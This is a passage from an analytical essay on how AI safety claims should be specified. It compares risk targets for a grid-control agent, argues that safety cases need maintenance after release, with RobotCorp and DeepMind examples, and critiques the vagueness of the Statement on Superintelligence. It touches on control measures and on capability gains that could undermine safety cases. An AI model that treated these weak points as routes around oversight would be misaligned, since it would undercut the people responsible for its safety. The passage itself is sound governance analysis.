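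> Choose the option that gives the lowest probability of B over ten years: keep the human operators, install the agent now, or test it for two more years and then install it.

Here the system is whichever option the company chooses, so the definition must also cover the operators' control room. Using the earlier estimates, the risks are 2%, 1.5% and 1.1%, so the company should test for two more years. If the horizon is three years, it should keep the operators.

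Comparisons are the best evidence for this goal, and they can be useful even when the absolute figures are wrong. If the company tests every option in the same simulated storms, and the simulator underestimates every risk by half, the ranking is still correct. The ranking may be wrong if the simulator underestimates the agent's risk by more than the operators'. A proof about the agent alone wouldn't show which is safer unless it bounded the agent's risk below the operators'.

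The company can also combine a limit with minimisation:

choose the π ∈ Π for which P(B | π) is smallest, provided that P(B | π) ≤ p

With a limit of 2%, all three options pass and the company picks the one at 1.1%. With a limit of 1%, none passes, not even leaving the operators in charge, and the company can't switch off the grid while it looks for something better. A combined goal therefore needs a rule for when no option passes. One reasonable rule is to use the option with the lowest risk for now, tell the regulator that it exceeds the limit, and set a date for finding a better one.

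### Keeping the claim up to date

A complete statement can still go out of date. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise most safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of release. In other industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, and warn of "paper safety", where people complete the document without thinking about the risk.

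Someone could fill in all eleven elements in that spirit, but an engineer can't tell whether an update has undermined a claim without knowing what the claim covered. In Barrett and colleagues' example, RobotCorp's claim applies to a particular model version, its surrounding software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code but can't add it to the product until the agent passes the checks again. The grid company could do the same by letting an updated agent suggest commands while the operators issue them.

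A claim that an AI model is unable to do something needs more than an expiry date. DeepMind's reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve models' understanding of their own situation, because it makes them more useful. This could invalidate the safety case before its four months are up. The reviewers recommend reopening a case when tests show a jump in capability, when the model gets a new use or when new information about threats appears.

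Switching off the system may not end the risk either. RobotCorp's robots would keep running the agent's code after the company suspended the agent, so Barrett and colleagues also propose auditing the products already sold and recalling them if necessary.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Public demands for safety are usually much shorter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which now has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably".

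As a safety goal, this leaves most of the list unspecified. The introduction mentions harms from economic obsolescence to human extinction, but the demand doesn't specify which of them "safely" refers to, or set a limit, horizon or baseline. The definition of the system also varies. The introduction defines superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), only requires it to outperform them at "most".

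The signatories of the superintelligence statement don't seem to want the same kind of safety claim. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether on their own or through misuse, which sounds like a guarantee. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he wants the risk to be "very low. Not zero", which is a limit without a number. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, asks for "adequate safety measures" and says that this isn't a ban in the usual sense. However, another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

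The consensus has to be that development "will" be done safely, so scientists would have to predict how developers will behave, including the careless ones. A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, replaces "will" with "can". If researchers found a safe method but one company ignored it, the later condition could still be met, while the original could not.

"Broad scientific consensus" is an incomplete condition on the evidence. If nine in ten experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the tenth put it at 50%, that might count as a broad consensus that the risk is tiny, yet the average estimate would be about 5%. "Strong public buy-in" has no threshold either. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, but the statement doesn't set the level of support needed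 to go ahead, or the countries where it is needed.

The statement does settle two things that many company policies leave to the company. It forbids development by default, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and it doesn't let the developer decide whether the proof is good enough.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any practical version of the demand would be unpleasant to sign. He thought it would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, and he couldn't see how research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Several people replied that he was asking too much of a short public statement. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a way for people to discover that others share their concern before they work out specific plans. This is also the institute's stated purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a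 former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, agreed that it wasn't a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Tegmark's reply is a good defence of the call for a prohibition. A campaign can establish that the public wants something stopped, and legislators can then define it, as they eventually had to do for child labour by setting working ages and hours. The reply is a weaker defence of the condition for lifting the prohibition, which was the part that worried Ball. Campaigners against child labour didn't propose allowing it again once scientists agreed it was safe. A government that adopted the statement could start with a rough definition of superintelligence and improve it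 later, but a developer applying to build one would need to know which harms to rule out, how small the remaining risk must be and who has to be convinced.
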